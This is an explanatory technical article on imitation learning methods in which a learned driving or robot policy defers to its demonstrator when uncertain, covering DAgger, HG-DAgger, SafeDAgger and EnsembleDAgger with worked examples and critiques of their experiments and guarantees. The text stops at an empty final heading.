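# Imitators that defer to the demonstrator when uncertain

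## Why imitators go wrong alone, and how asking for help works

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the *imitator*, learns a task from examples of a *demonstrator* doing it. The demonstrator is usually a human and sometimes another program. The imitator learns a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easy to show but hard to specify. For example, many people can drive down a motorway, but it is difficult to write a formula that scores how well they drive.

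After training, most imitators act alone. Others act alone only when confident, and otherwise send the demonstrator a *query*, a request to choose the next action or to say what it would be. If the imitator then carries out the demonstrator's action instead of its own, that is a *deferral*. Imitators that can't send queries tend to fail in a particular way, which is easiest to see in the simplest method.

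### Behaviour cloning and the drifting car

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning with actions as the labels. The demonstrator does the task while a recorder stores each situation and the action taken in it. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. Nobody consults the demonstrator afterwards. Researchers applied this method to lane keeping in the 1980s. A University of Washington lecture on imitation learning gives the early example of ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a test vehicle from 30-by-32-pixel images. The method is still standard, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches it first among three foundational techniques.

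Supervised learning assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. This is often close enough to true for a program that sorts photographs, because mislabelling one cat has no effect on the next photograph. But when an imitator drives a car, its errors affect what it sees next. Suppose the demonstrator always kept to the middle of the lane, and the imitator steers slightly too far to the right. The camera now shows the road from an angle that hardly occurs in the recordings, so the next steering command is closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car further out, where there are even fewer recordings. This gap between the training situations and the ones the imitator's own actions lead to is called *distribution shift*.

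Recording more good driving does not always help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to copy a human's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The program kept falling off, and adding laps made no difference because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. They got the same result in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator would get stuck against obstacles, a position the demonstrator had never been in.

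### How fast the errors grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse behaviour cloning can do than the demonstrator as episodes get longer. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's with probability e in the situations the demonstrator visits. Then behaviour cloning's total penalty over the episode is at most T²e higher than the demonstrator's. The imitator has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about e, and after that mistake it may be lost for the rest of the episode, which is at most T steps.

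For T = 100 and e = 0.01, meaning the policy agrees with its demonstrator 99% of the time, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of a 100-step episode can't exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this policy.

Ross and colleagues report an example by Kääriäinen, a sequence prediction task in which each prediction depends on the one before. The expected number of mistakes is exactly T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e). At T = 100 and e = 0.01, this comes to about 29 mistakes, where independent errors would give one. At e = 0.001 it comes to 4.7, against 0.1 for independent errors. They also cite a worse case, an imitation problem from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, in which the cloned policy's total cost is (1 − eT) times the demonstrator's, plus T²e. At T = 100 and e = 0.01 that is 100, the highest cost an episode can have, so the bound cannot be tightened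 in general.

The better bound also requires *recoverability*. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can always bring the car back within a few steps, u is a small constant. Ross and colleagues prove that if an imitator's error rate is e *on the situations it reaches itself*, its total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTe. With T = 100 and e = 0.01, this bound is 1 for u = 1 and 5 for u = 5, instead of 100. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u grows to the order of T and the advantage disappears.

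Comparing 100 with 1 somewhat overstates the second bound's advantage, because e in that bound is the error rate in the situations an imperfect imitator gets into, where 1% is harder to reach than on the demonstrator's clean laps.

### The DAgger loop

For an imitator to have a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, someone has to supply the correct actions for those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) for this, and almost all later methods in the field modify it.

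1. The demonstrator does the task, and each situation goes into a dataset with the demonstrator's action.
2. A learning algorithm trains an imitator on the dataset.
3. The imitator does the task, and a recorder keeps every situation it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
4. The demonstrator states, for each of those situations, the action it would have chosen.
5. The new pairs join the old ones, the algorithm trains a new imitator on the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 3.

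At the end, the engineer keeps the imitator that did best on validation. In an optional variant of step 3, the demonstrator chooses the action at each time step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round. This keeps early, error-prone imitators from filling the dataset with situations that a competent one would never reach.

On the floating track, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, DAgger's policy hardly ever fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The theory guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the imitators has a total cost that exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTe plus a constant, where e is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If no policy in the chosen class can copy the demonstrator in all those situations, e stays large and the guarantee is weak.

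### What later theory took back

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the contrast between T² and T, long a main argument for interactive methods, is weaker evidence for them than people had thought.

Their analysis looks at the probability that the imitator and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run, instead of at single steps. The two act identically until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and distribution shift adds nothing to it. If the imitator is trained on n recorded runs with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the imitator assigns less probability to what the demonstrator did, the probability of any disagreement falls to the order of log(number of candidate policies)/n, with no factor of T. A run containing a disagreement loses at most T, so the extra loss grows with T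 and not with its square. They also prove a converse, that on one task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, every method, interactive or not, loses an amount of order T/n.

The T²e bound still holds for a given e, but it doesn't imply that behaviour cloning always needs demonstrations in proportion to T². In a simulated walking task, Foster and colleagues varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and found that the imitator's shortfall, on a fixed reward scale, hardly changed.

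The result assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true demonstrator is exactly one of the candidate policies. The experiments guaranteed this by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the demonstrator. The result also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The fast rate is for deterministic demonstrators; if the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of runs needed can again grow as T². If every candidate policy falls short of the demonstrator by some fixed error rate a, the performance gap under standard behaviour cloning can again grow as T²a, however much data there is.

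A human driver is not deterministic and does not exactly match any policy on a list of candidates, so I would not read the result as a reason to stop asking for help. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task on which interactive learning beats learning from recordings alone by an arbitrarily large margin. The demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but repairing a wrong first action is simple. A method that has only recordings must learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can skip it and learn the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, and I agree, but it probably describes a lot of ordinary skill. Their comparison also covers only learning, since the demonstrator in their interactive setting annotates while the imitator acts and never takes control.

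### Why the labels are expensive, and sometimes bad

DAgger needs a label for every situation the imitator visits. For the kart, that is about 20,000 steering values over 20 rounds. Most are for stretches of track where the imitator was already doing well, so they teach it little.

The less obvious problem is the quality of the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds, and adjusting. With β at zero, the human's wheel does nothing. With β between zero and one, control switches between human and machine, which the human experiences as steering lag and starts to compensate for. In both cases, the labels record how a person behaves with a faulty wheel. Pilots similarly overcorrect when they sense that an automatic system is sharing their controls, which can set the aircraft oscillating. Raising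 β gives the human more control, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again.

In their simulated driving task, DAgger did become unstable in the later rounds, as β fell from 0.85 to about 0.44. They suspect the perceived lag was the cause, but they did not isolate it. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds a difficulty that no amount of control would remove: people act partly on memory, so the same person may label the same situation differently on two occasions.

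### Two things a query can do

A "query" can mean asking the demonstrator for a training label, which improves the next imitator, or for the action that the machine carries out now. A car with two wheels on the verge gets no help from a label of "left" that is only used in tonight's retraining. A human who grabs the wheel can save the car, but the imitator learns nothing from this unless the correction is recorded.

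DAgger with β = 0 collects the demonstrator's labels but never defers. With β above zero, it defers at random, whether or not the situation is dangerous. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that even some schemes built around uncertainty don't always carry out the demonstrator's action after requesting it, so that the imitator sees a wider range of situations. This may help training, but it gives up some of the protection that deferring provides. Before judging a scheme that "asks when uncertain", it helps to know whether it lets the demonstrator's action replace the imitator's or only collects that action as a label.

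### Who decides when the demonstrator takes over

In *human-gated* control, a person watches the imitator and decides when to take over. The standard example is HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues. The imitator drives until the human judges that it has left the set of safe situations. The human then takes uninterrupted control, steers back to safety, and hands the car back. Only the human's actions during these recoveries enter the dataset. The labels therefore come from a person who is actually driving, and they cover the situations where the imitator was going wrong.

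The trials used a real car and simulated obstacles. A human at a second steering wheel took control by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. All the methods started from the same behaviour-cloning policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In the on-vehicle test data, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. As Kelly and colleagues warn, this is too little driving for statistical confidence. HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation, where there was more data.

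The method requires somebody to watch all the time and react quickly. Its designers note that it is unsuitable where a human cannot spot danger in time.

*Robot-gated* control moves the decision to the system. An early and unusually complete version comes from Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, before DAgger. Earlier systems had asked for help below a confidence level that somebody picked by hand. Theirs calculates its thresholds from the data, and it runs two checks before each action:

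- **Is the situation unfamiliar?** The system measures the distance to the nearest demonstrated situation and asks if this exceeds three times the average distance between neighbours in the dataset.
- **Is it ambiguous?** The system asks if the classifier's confidence in its chosen action falls below a threshold, which it sets to the average confidence of the classifier's own mistakes on held-out data. Each boundary between actions gets its own threshold.

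An imitator can't rely on confidence alone to decide when to ask for help. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of that region, where there is no data.

When either check fails, the system pauses and the teacher chooses an action, which the system stores and carries out. A second component lets the teacher correct an action after the system has taken it. The correction becomes a label for the earlier situation but comes too late to prevent the mistake.

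| Scheme | What brings in the demonstrator | Stored as a label? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, β = 0 | Every visited situation | Yes | No |
| DAgger, β > 0 | Every visited situation | Yes | On a random share β of steps |
| HG-DAgger | The watching human | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence-based requests | The system's two checks | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections after the event | The watching human | Yes | No |

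Chernova and Veloso compared five versions in a simulated motorway where the car cannot brake and has to weave through slower traffic. All began with the same 300 demonstrations. When the teacher alone chose what to demonstrate, training took 1,300 demonstrations in all, and the final policy spent 2.7% of its time in contact with another car. When the system chose, using its adjustable thresholds, training took 504 demonstrations and contact fell to 1.9%. Corrections alone took 547, and requests and corrections together took 703. Both eliminated collisions.

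The system was better than its teacher at finding informative situations, but it still hit other cars because it merged too close while confident that it was right. A robot-gated imitator cannot ask for help with an error it does not detect. This is the central weakness of all such methods, and later signals for when to ask are largely attempts to reduce it. The experiment was also easier than real driving because the simulator stopped while the car waited for an answer.

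### Worlds that restart and worlds that do not

The kart goes back to the middle of the track when it falls off. Cohen and colleagues call such an environment *restarting*, and give the example of a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. A system with only one car is in a *non-restarting* environment. They observe that all earlier formal work, and the experiments they review, assumed restarts.

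Restarts make the problem easier by limiting the damage from a mistake to the rest of one episode, which is why both bounds contain T. That limit disappears in a single life with no end, where there is no finite T. Restarts also give the learner independent runs to average over, which the proofs use. DAgger teaches recovery by first letting the imitator get into trouble, which is acceptable only if the trouble is survivable.

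Training in a simulator that can be restarted can prepare a system to act in a world that can't be, if the simulation is accurate. Cohen and colleagues doubt that accurate simulation is often possible. They give the example of an imitator of a software sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate everything clients might want. Physical robots are an intermediate case. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), lists the time, equipment and human effort that real attempts and resets require, and notes that a failure may leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan. Where restarts are difficult or impossible, the imitator has to ask for help before it makes a mistake, and the demonstrator's action has to be carried out instead of the imitator's.

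### The choices a builder faces

The first is the signal, a quantity that the system can compute before it acts and that rises when it is about to go wrong. Distance and classifier confidence are the oldest candidates. Others are the imitator's error as predicted by a separate model (as in SafeDAgger), disagreement among several imitators, and the estimated chance of failing the task.

The threshold at which the signal triggers a request can matter as much as the signal. With the best single threshold that Chernova and Veloso found by hand, their system needed 1,008 demonstrations instead of 504 and ended with twice the collision rate. Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of several networks on the same task, logged how much the networks disagreed when the human intervened, and used the average of the last quarter of the log as their threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about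 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started with disagreement above that threshold as when it started below it.

The next step is to plan the handover, because a human needs an uninterrupted stretch of control to steer well, and someone must decide when it ends. The builder then has to test the imitator with and without the demonstrator available, counting requests for help as well as failures. The last step is to establish which bound can be proved and whether it requires restarts, recoverability or realizability. A bound on failures means little without a bound on queries, because an imitator that always asked would trivially satisfy it, as Cohen and colleagues note of their own theorems.

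## Asking when a learned predictor expects an error: SafeDAgger

An imitator's confidence doesn't help detect the mistakes it makes confidently, which is why Chernova and Veloso's simulated car kept hitting other cars. A builder can instead record the imitator's errors and train a second model to predict them. Zhang and Cho (2016) did this for a simulated car in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their method, SafeDAgger, uses the second model inside the DAgger loop.

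### Predicting a disagreement without asking

The signal is the *deviation*, the squared distance between the imitator's action and the demonstrator's in the same situation. For the car this is

deviation = (imitator's steering − demonstrator's steering)²,

where steering runs from −1 to 1. The imitator also decides whether to brake, but the deviation ignores that decision. A threshold τ then sorts situations into two groups: "safe" (label 1) if the deviation is at most τ, and "unsafe" (label 0) if it is larger. With the value that Zhang and Cho chose, τ = 0.0025, the two steering commands may differ by up to 0.05, a fortieth of the full range.

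Computing the deviation takes the demonstrator's action, which is the expensive part. They therefore train a classifier, the *safety policy*, to guess the label from the camera image without asking. Its training data are situations where the demonstrator's action is already on record, so the true label y is known. The classifier outputs p, its probability that y = 1, and training minimises the average cross-entropy loss:

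−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the imitator was within the threshold and 2.30 when it was not. A missed error and an equally confident false alarm receive the same loss, even though on a road a missed error can wreck the car and a false alarm takes only a moment of the demonstrator's time.

The classifier is a small network whose input is the features that the imitator's last convolutional layer extracts from the image.

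### The algorithm line by line

1. The demonstrator drives, and a recorder stores the first dataset.
2. The demonstrator drives again to produce a second dataset, which only the classifier uses.
3. A learning algorithm trains the first imitator on the first dataset. This is behaviour cloning.
4. The classifier trains on both datasets, with labels computed from the first imitator's deviations.
5. A loop begins, which repeats lines 6 to 10 for a chosen number of rounds.
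6. The car drives under shared control. At each step the imitator steers if the classifier's output is "safe", and the demonstrator steers otherwise.
7. The algorithm throws away every situation that the classifier judged safe.
8. The remaining situations join the imitator's dataset with the demonstrator's actions as labels.
9. A new imitator trains on the enlarged dataset.
10. The classifier trains again, on the second dataset plus the enlarged one, with labels computed from the new imitator's deviations.
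11. The loop ends.
12. The algorithm returns the last imitator and the last classifier.

SafeDAgger also trains the classifier on a second dataset because the imitator has already fitted the first, so its errors there are unusually small. A classifier trained only on the first dataset would learn that the imitator rarely errs.

The method saves labels at line 7 by keeping only the situations in which the demonstrator was steering, so every request for help yields both a safe action and a training example. Line 12 also returns the classifier, so the car can still request help after training, unlike an imitator trained by DAgger.

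### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho used TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The training tracks had 40 other cars as traffic. The demonstrator was a rule-based program that read the car's exact position, heading, speed and distance to other cars from the simulator, and kept its lane, overtook or braked accordingly. The imitator received only a camera image of 160 by 72 pixels. At τ = 0.0025, 77.70% of the initial training examples counted as safe.

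SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples in three rounds. For comparison, DAgger's imitator drove alone and collected up to 390,000 examples a round, from which the experimenters drew random samples of the same sizes. Each car drove up to three laps of each test track, with and without traffic, and a run ended if the car left the track.

Even before any extra rounds, the cloned imitator drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the demonstrator. At that stage, the demonstrator drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it, and its share fell from round to round. After the third round, SafeDAgger's imitator drove perfectly on its own, while DAgger's had improved more slowly. Zhang and Cho suspect that the classifier creates a curriculum by picking examples of the right difficulty for the current imitator.

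"Perfectly" refers to nine laps in each traffic condition. If laps are independent, nine laps without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 28% per lap.

The reported reduction in queries is also overstated. The version published at a conference the following year, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, reports that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. That ratio comes from the last round, 390,000 queries to 10,000; in the first two rounds it is at most 13. DAgger's count also includes labels that its training never used. Because the demonstrator did not steer in those rounds, the experimenters could have drawn DAgger's random training samples before requesting labels, and so asked for 70,000 in all, the same number as SafeDAgger. The experiment does show that the imitator learned more from 70,000 examples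 chosen by the classifier than from 70,000 chosen at random.

The simulated car makes 30 decisions a second, and no human can take the wheel in a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and Cho therefore trained the classifier in one additional run to predict the deviation one second in advance. They report a similar trend, without figures, and conclude that the method is realistic to deploy. A second's warning helps, but the demonstrator in this run was still a program that can take over instantly and steer well for a single frame. A human given control for such short periods would face the steering lag that Kelly and colleagues describe. The experiment did not count handovers, and a later variant, LazyDAgger, was designed mainly to reduce them.

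### Disagreement is not danger

The classifier's label is "safe", but what it predicts is agreement with the demonstrator. The two can come apart in either direction.

Suppose a slow car is ahead and the lanes on both sides are free. The demonstrator steers left at −0.2 and the imitator steers right at 0.2. The deviation is 0.16, which is 64 times the threshold. Either manoeuvre would have been fine, so a request here uses the demonstrator's time without preventing any harm.

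Now suppose the car is on a mountain road at 20 metres per second, with half a metre between its wheels and the drop. The imitator steers 0.04 too far towards the edge, a deviation of 0.0016, which is within the threshold. If full steering turns the front wheels by 20 degrees and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, this error moves the car about a metre sideways in one second, so it goes over the edge after roughly 0.7 seconds. The demonstrator would steer back harder as the edge came closer, so the deviation would eventually exceed τ, but perhaps too late for steering to help. If the imitator instead steers exactly as the demonstrator does but fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the deviation stays at zero until the collision.

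Including the brake in the deviation would fix the lorry case. The mountain road is harder, because no single τ suits both a cliff edge and an empty plain. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) similarly object in *EnsembleDAgger* that a fixed threshold is too strict far from a wall and too lax close to it. They also found, on a simulated pendulum, that an imitator can agree with its demonstrator by chance in unfamiliar and often dangerous states. They tested the exact rule, which compares the two actions directly, not the learned classifier that approximates it, so a more accurate classifier would not remove the fault.

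### Errors the classifier never hears about

In practice the classifier also makes mistakes. Zhang and Cho give two reasons to expect it to be more reliable than the imitator. One is that it has a separate training set, which they think makes it more robust in unseen situations. But the demonstrator drives to collect that set (line 2), so it covers the same well-driven stretches of road as the first set. It gives a fair estimate of the imitator's errors on those stretches, but no information about places the demonstrator never goes.

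The other reason is that the classifier's task is easier. The imitator must learn a complicated mapping from images to steering angles, while the classifier may only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. The paper's sample frames support this. After the first training stage, the classifier's output seemed to depend on whether other cars were present and whether the car was entering a sharp bend.

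Predicting errors is plausibly easier than driving when the imitator is weak, because a weak imitator handles most crowded roads badly. As the imitator improves, its errors become rarer and more specific, and crowding no longer predicts them well. Predicting the exact size of each error would be nearly as hard as learning to drive. If the only action is a steering angle, for example, knowing the exact size of the imitator's error would narrow the right angle to two candidates. The classifier therefore has an easier task than the driver only while a rough prediction is good enough.

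Two features of the design make missed errors hard to correct. First, the classifier uses the imitator's own features, so it is likely to miss whatever the imitator's network has not learned to distinguish. If that network represents a fallen branch as a shadow, the classifier receives the same representation. Second, line 7 discards every situation the classifier judges safe, so the demonstrator never labels it. The demonstrator's action exposes a false alarm, which the next round of training can correct, but a missed error leaves no such evidence. The car may later drift into a situation that does trigger a request, but the moment where the error began stays out of the data.

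The experiment does not show how often this happened, because Zhang and Cho report no error rate for the classifier. About 22% of the initial training examples exceeded the threshold, but the demonstrator drove only 7% to 11% of the time in the tests. The test driving may have been easier, or the classifier may have missed some large deviations.

### Does SafeDAgger inherit DAgger's guarantee?

Zhang and Cho state that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually. They argue that once τ exceeds every deviation, the demonstrator never steers, so the method reduces to DAgger with β = 0.

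That is true of the driving in line 6 but not of the data. If every situation counts as safe, line 7 keeps none of them, so the dataset stops growing and the imitator never changes again. DAgger with β = 0 would have labelled them all. With τ = 0, almost every situation counts as unsafe and the demonstrator drives nearly all the time, which amounts to recording more good driving. Both extremes are forms of behaviour cloning. To recover DAgger, one would have to delete line 7 and have the demonstrator label the situations it filters out.

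The proof by Ross and colleagues measures each round's loss over *all* the situations that the current policy visits, while SafeDAgger trains only on a selection of them. The classifier predicts that the current imitator will not err in the rest. Even if that prediction is correct, the next imitator trains without labels for those situations and may do worse in them.

The proof also needs the demonstrator's average share of control to go to zero. With τ fixed, that share fell in the experiment, but no theorem guarantees that it goes to zero. Ross and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator takes each step with probability β, the situations visited over T steps differ from those the imitator would reach alone by at most 2Tβ, on a measure whose maximum is 2. At β = 7.11%, the bound exceeds that maximum after 14 steps, less than half a second of driving, and is then uninformative. The lemma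 also assumes random handovers, so it does not cover SafeDAgger's, which happen when the imitator is expected to go wrong.

A perfect classifier would support a weaker claim, that every steering command the car carries out is within 0.05 of what the demonstrator would have chosen at that moment. This limits the error at each step but doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as the mountain road example shows, and nobody has a perfect classifier.

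### Later versions

Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, replaced the two labels with seven, one for safe driving and six for unsafe driving that combine low or high speed with a left turn, a right turn or a straight. Before each round, their method scores how badly the imitator does on each unsafe type and directs queries mainly to the two worst. Both their method and ordinary SafeDAgger made 3,200 queries over ten rounds, again to a rule-based demonstrator. Over 90% of their method's queries went to high-speed turns. On three unseen tracks, the average distance between its imitator's actions and the demonstrator's was 13%, 34% and 10% lower than with SafeDAgger.

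Those figures measure prediction error, and the comparison doesn't cover crashes or completed laps. The selective method also lets the imitator keep driving through some segments classed as unsafe, if the average error for that type of segment is small. This gives up some protection during training in exchange for more useful labels.

A more recent method judges the proposed action as well as the situation, as Zhang and Cho had suggested. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a score towards −1 for the human's action and towards +1 for the imitator's action when the two differ by more than a threshold. A second training term links the score at each step to the score at the next, so a high value spreads back to the steps before a disagreement. This builds in the early warning that SafeDAgger needed a separate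 run to learn. They report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, a method based on novelty and risk. The score still measures disagreement, and a human has to watch the first few runs from start to finish.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prediction of deviation with a computed tube around the states the demonstrator is likely to pass through. The imitator may act differently from the demonstrator as long as it stays well inside the tube. This tolerates harmless disagreements and needs no classifier, but the system must know how far into the task it is to pick the right section of the tube.

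Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, object to the retraining in line 10 because a gate that depends on one imitator goes out of date whenever that imitator changes. Their robot arm calls for help when its estimated progress drops or stalls. A general-purpose model makes this estimate from camera images and a written instruction. The same settings worked across tasks and imitators. But progress drops only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when a gripper lets go of a block but too late when a robot has driven off a cliff.

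## Asking when several imitators disagree: EnsembleDAgger

SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict the imitator's errors, but that model learns mostly from well-driven stretches of road. EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, instead trains several imitators on the same demonstrations and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

### A cheap substitute for a Gaussian process

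The idea comes from the Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data points. For any new input, it gives a mean, which is its best estimate, and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The variance is close to zero near the data points and grows with distance from them. A deferring imitator needs this kind of uncertainty measure, but a Gaussian process takes a lot of computation for large datasets and for inputs as big as a camera image.

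An ensemble of neural networks gives similar numbers more cheaply. Each network starts from different random weights. Where there are demonstrations, training pulls all the networks towards the same actions. Elsewhere nothing does, so their outputs tend to spread out. If K networks propose the actions a₁ to a_K, then

mean m = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

variance v = [(a₁ − m)² + … + (a_K − m)²] / K.

The imitator's proposed action is the mean.

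Menda and colleagues compared ten such networks with a Gaussian process on a wavy curve with eight data points, and their uncertainty bands looked similar. But they had first rescaled the bands to the same total width, so the test is evidence that the ensemble gets the shape of the uncertainty right, but not its size. A variance of 0.01 has no fixed meaning, so a builder has to find the threshold by experiment. It is harder to say whether an ensemble can stand in for a true Bayesian posterior.

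### Two tests before the imitator may act

EnsembleDAgger lets the imitator act only if the deviation is at most τ and the variance is at most a second threshold, χ. Otherwise, the demonstrator acts. The deviation is again the squared distance between the imitator's action and the demonstrator's.

Suppose five networks steer a car, with τ = 0.0025 as in SafeDAgger and χ = 0.001.

| | Familiar bend | Unfamiliar road |
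|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | −0.30, 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, −0.10 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Variance (limit 0.001) | 0.0002 | 0.058 |
| Demonstrator's action | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Deviation (limit 0.0025) | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Who steers | Imitator | Demonstrator |

On the unfamiliar road, the mean of the networks' outputs happens to be almost exactly right, so the deviation test alone would let the imitator steer. The variance test keeps the demonstrator in control because the outputs differ widely and their next mean could be far off.

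The deviation test matters in the opposite case. Suppose a branch has fallen across the familiar bend, and all five networks respond to it as they would to a shadow. They make the same predictions as before, with a variance of 0.0002, while the demonstrator steers around the branch at −0.20. The deviation is 0.096, 38 times the limit, and is the only sign that something is wrong.

The variance measures familiarity, which Menda and colleagues use as a proxy for safety. They assume that the demonstrator keeps a margin from danger, so situations like the demonstrated ones are probably safe. They concede that the assumption fails at "bottlenecks", where the demonstrator often has to pass close to danger. The mountain road from the discussion of SafeDAgger is a bottleneck. If the demonstrator drives it every day, the networks will agree there, and a steering error of 0.04 will pass both tests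 and send the car over the edge.

### The pendulum and the cheetah

In the first experiment, a motor has to balance an inverted pendulum. The demonstrator is a formula with limited torque, and a run fails if the pendulum reaches a state from which the demonstrator cannot recover. Menda and colleagues tried the two tests separately, with χ = 0.001 for the variance test and τ = 0.1 or 0.05 for the deviation test. They trained each version for six rounds, collecting one run per round, and repeated this 30 times. The variance test had no failures in 180 runs, and its imitator also learned fastest. The deviation test had failures at both settings. The stricter setting had fewer but slowed learning.

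Thirty runs without a failure in a round are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 10% in that round. The deviation test also had a looser threshold, which let the imitator act in a region many times larger than the variance test did. A separate comparison gave both tests regions of the same size. The variance test placed its region around the demonstrated states, so the imitator took the pendulum to the edge of the familiar states before the demonstrator took over, and labels from that edge are especially useful for training.

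The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, and an ensemble of five networks. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each test, with 100 repetitions of each. They scored the imitator acting alone, and the imitator and demonstrator acting together during data collection. For the same loss in the joint score, the variance test produced the better imitator. Applying both tests always raised the joint score, but it produced a better imitator than the variance test alone at only one of the five settings, and the gain was small. The score rewards distance covered, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety in the usual sense.

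### The rule saves no labels

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that could easily supply an action at every step. EnsembleDAgger needs that action to compute the deviation. Like plain DAgger, it adds every visited situation to the dataset with a label.

Menda and colleagues remark that the demonstrator needs to be queried only when the variance is low, since a high variance already gives control to the demonstrator. But the demonstrator then has to act. Either way, the demonstrator must supply an action at every step, so this rule for deciding who acts cannot be used after the demonstrator has left. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, call this constant involvement unrealistic for human demonstrators.

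A builder can save labels by dropping the deviation test. The system then computes the variance before each action and calls the demonstrator only if the variance exceeds the threshold. ThriftyDAgger uses ensemble variance this way to measure novelty, alongside a separate estimate of risk. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses variance after a robot fails a task. It finds the three moments with the highest variance and shows the human short clips to correct. The human doesn't have to watch whole attempts, but the method does not prevent the failure. It computes variance by running a single network many times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

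Without the deviation test, however, the system has no way to detect the fallen branch.

### Missing data and varied demonstrators

Two kinds of uncertainty can affect the variance. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variety in the demonstrator's own behaviour. More demonstrations reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the demonstrator passes a parked van on the left half the time, steering at −0.5, and on the right the other half, steering at 0.5. A network trained to minimise squared error, like those in EnsembleDAgger, learns the average, 0, which steers straight into the van. If each of five networks learns from its own random sample of 20 passes, the averages they learn will typically have a variance of about 0.01. This is above χ, so the system asks the demonstrator. With 2,000 passes each, the variance falls to about 0.0001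 and the system stops asking, even though all five networks still steer into the van.

More expressive networks can each pick one side. They might predict −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which has a variance of 0.24. The system now asks for help even though each network's prediction is a good action. Menda and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the demonstrator mostly does one thing in each situation.

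One remedy is to have each network predict a variance as well as a mean. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, the average of the predicted variances then measures the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means measures the epistemic part. After thousands of passes by the van, each network would predict a mean near 0 and a variance near 0.25, so the system could attribute the uncertainty to variety in the demonstrations rather than to missing data.

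It would still have to decide whether variety is a reason to ask. Variety isn't a reason in the van example, provided the imitator can commit to one side. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) describes a case where asking is useful. A simulated robot learned from demonstrations of opening three different drawers, and nothing in the data indicated which drawer the human wanted. A few steps of human guidance would help, but more demonstrations would not. The two cases can look alike in the data, because recorded actions don't show whether the demonstrator cared about the choice.

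### When the networks are wrong together

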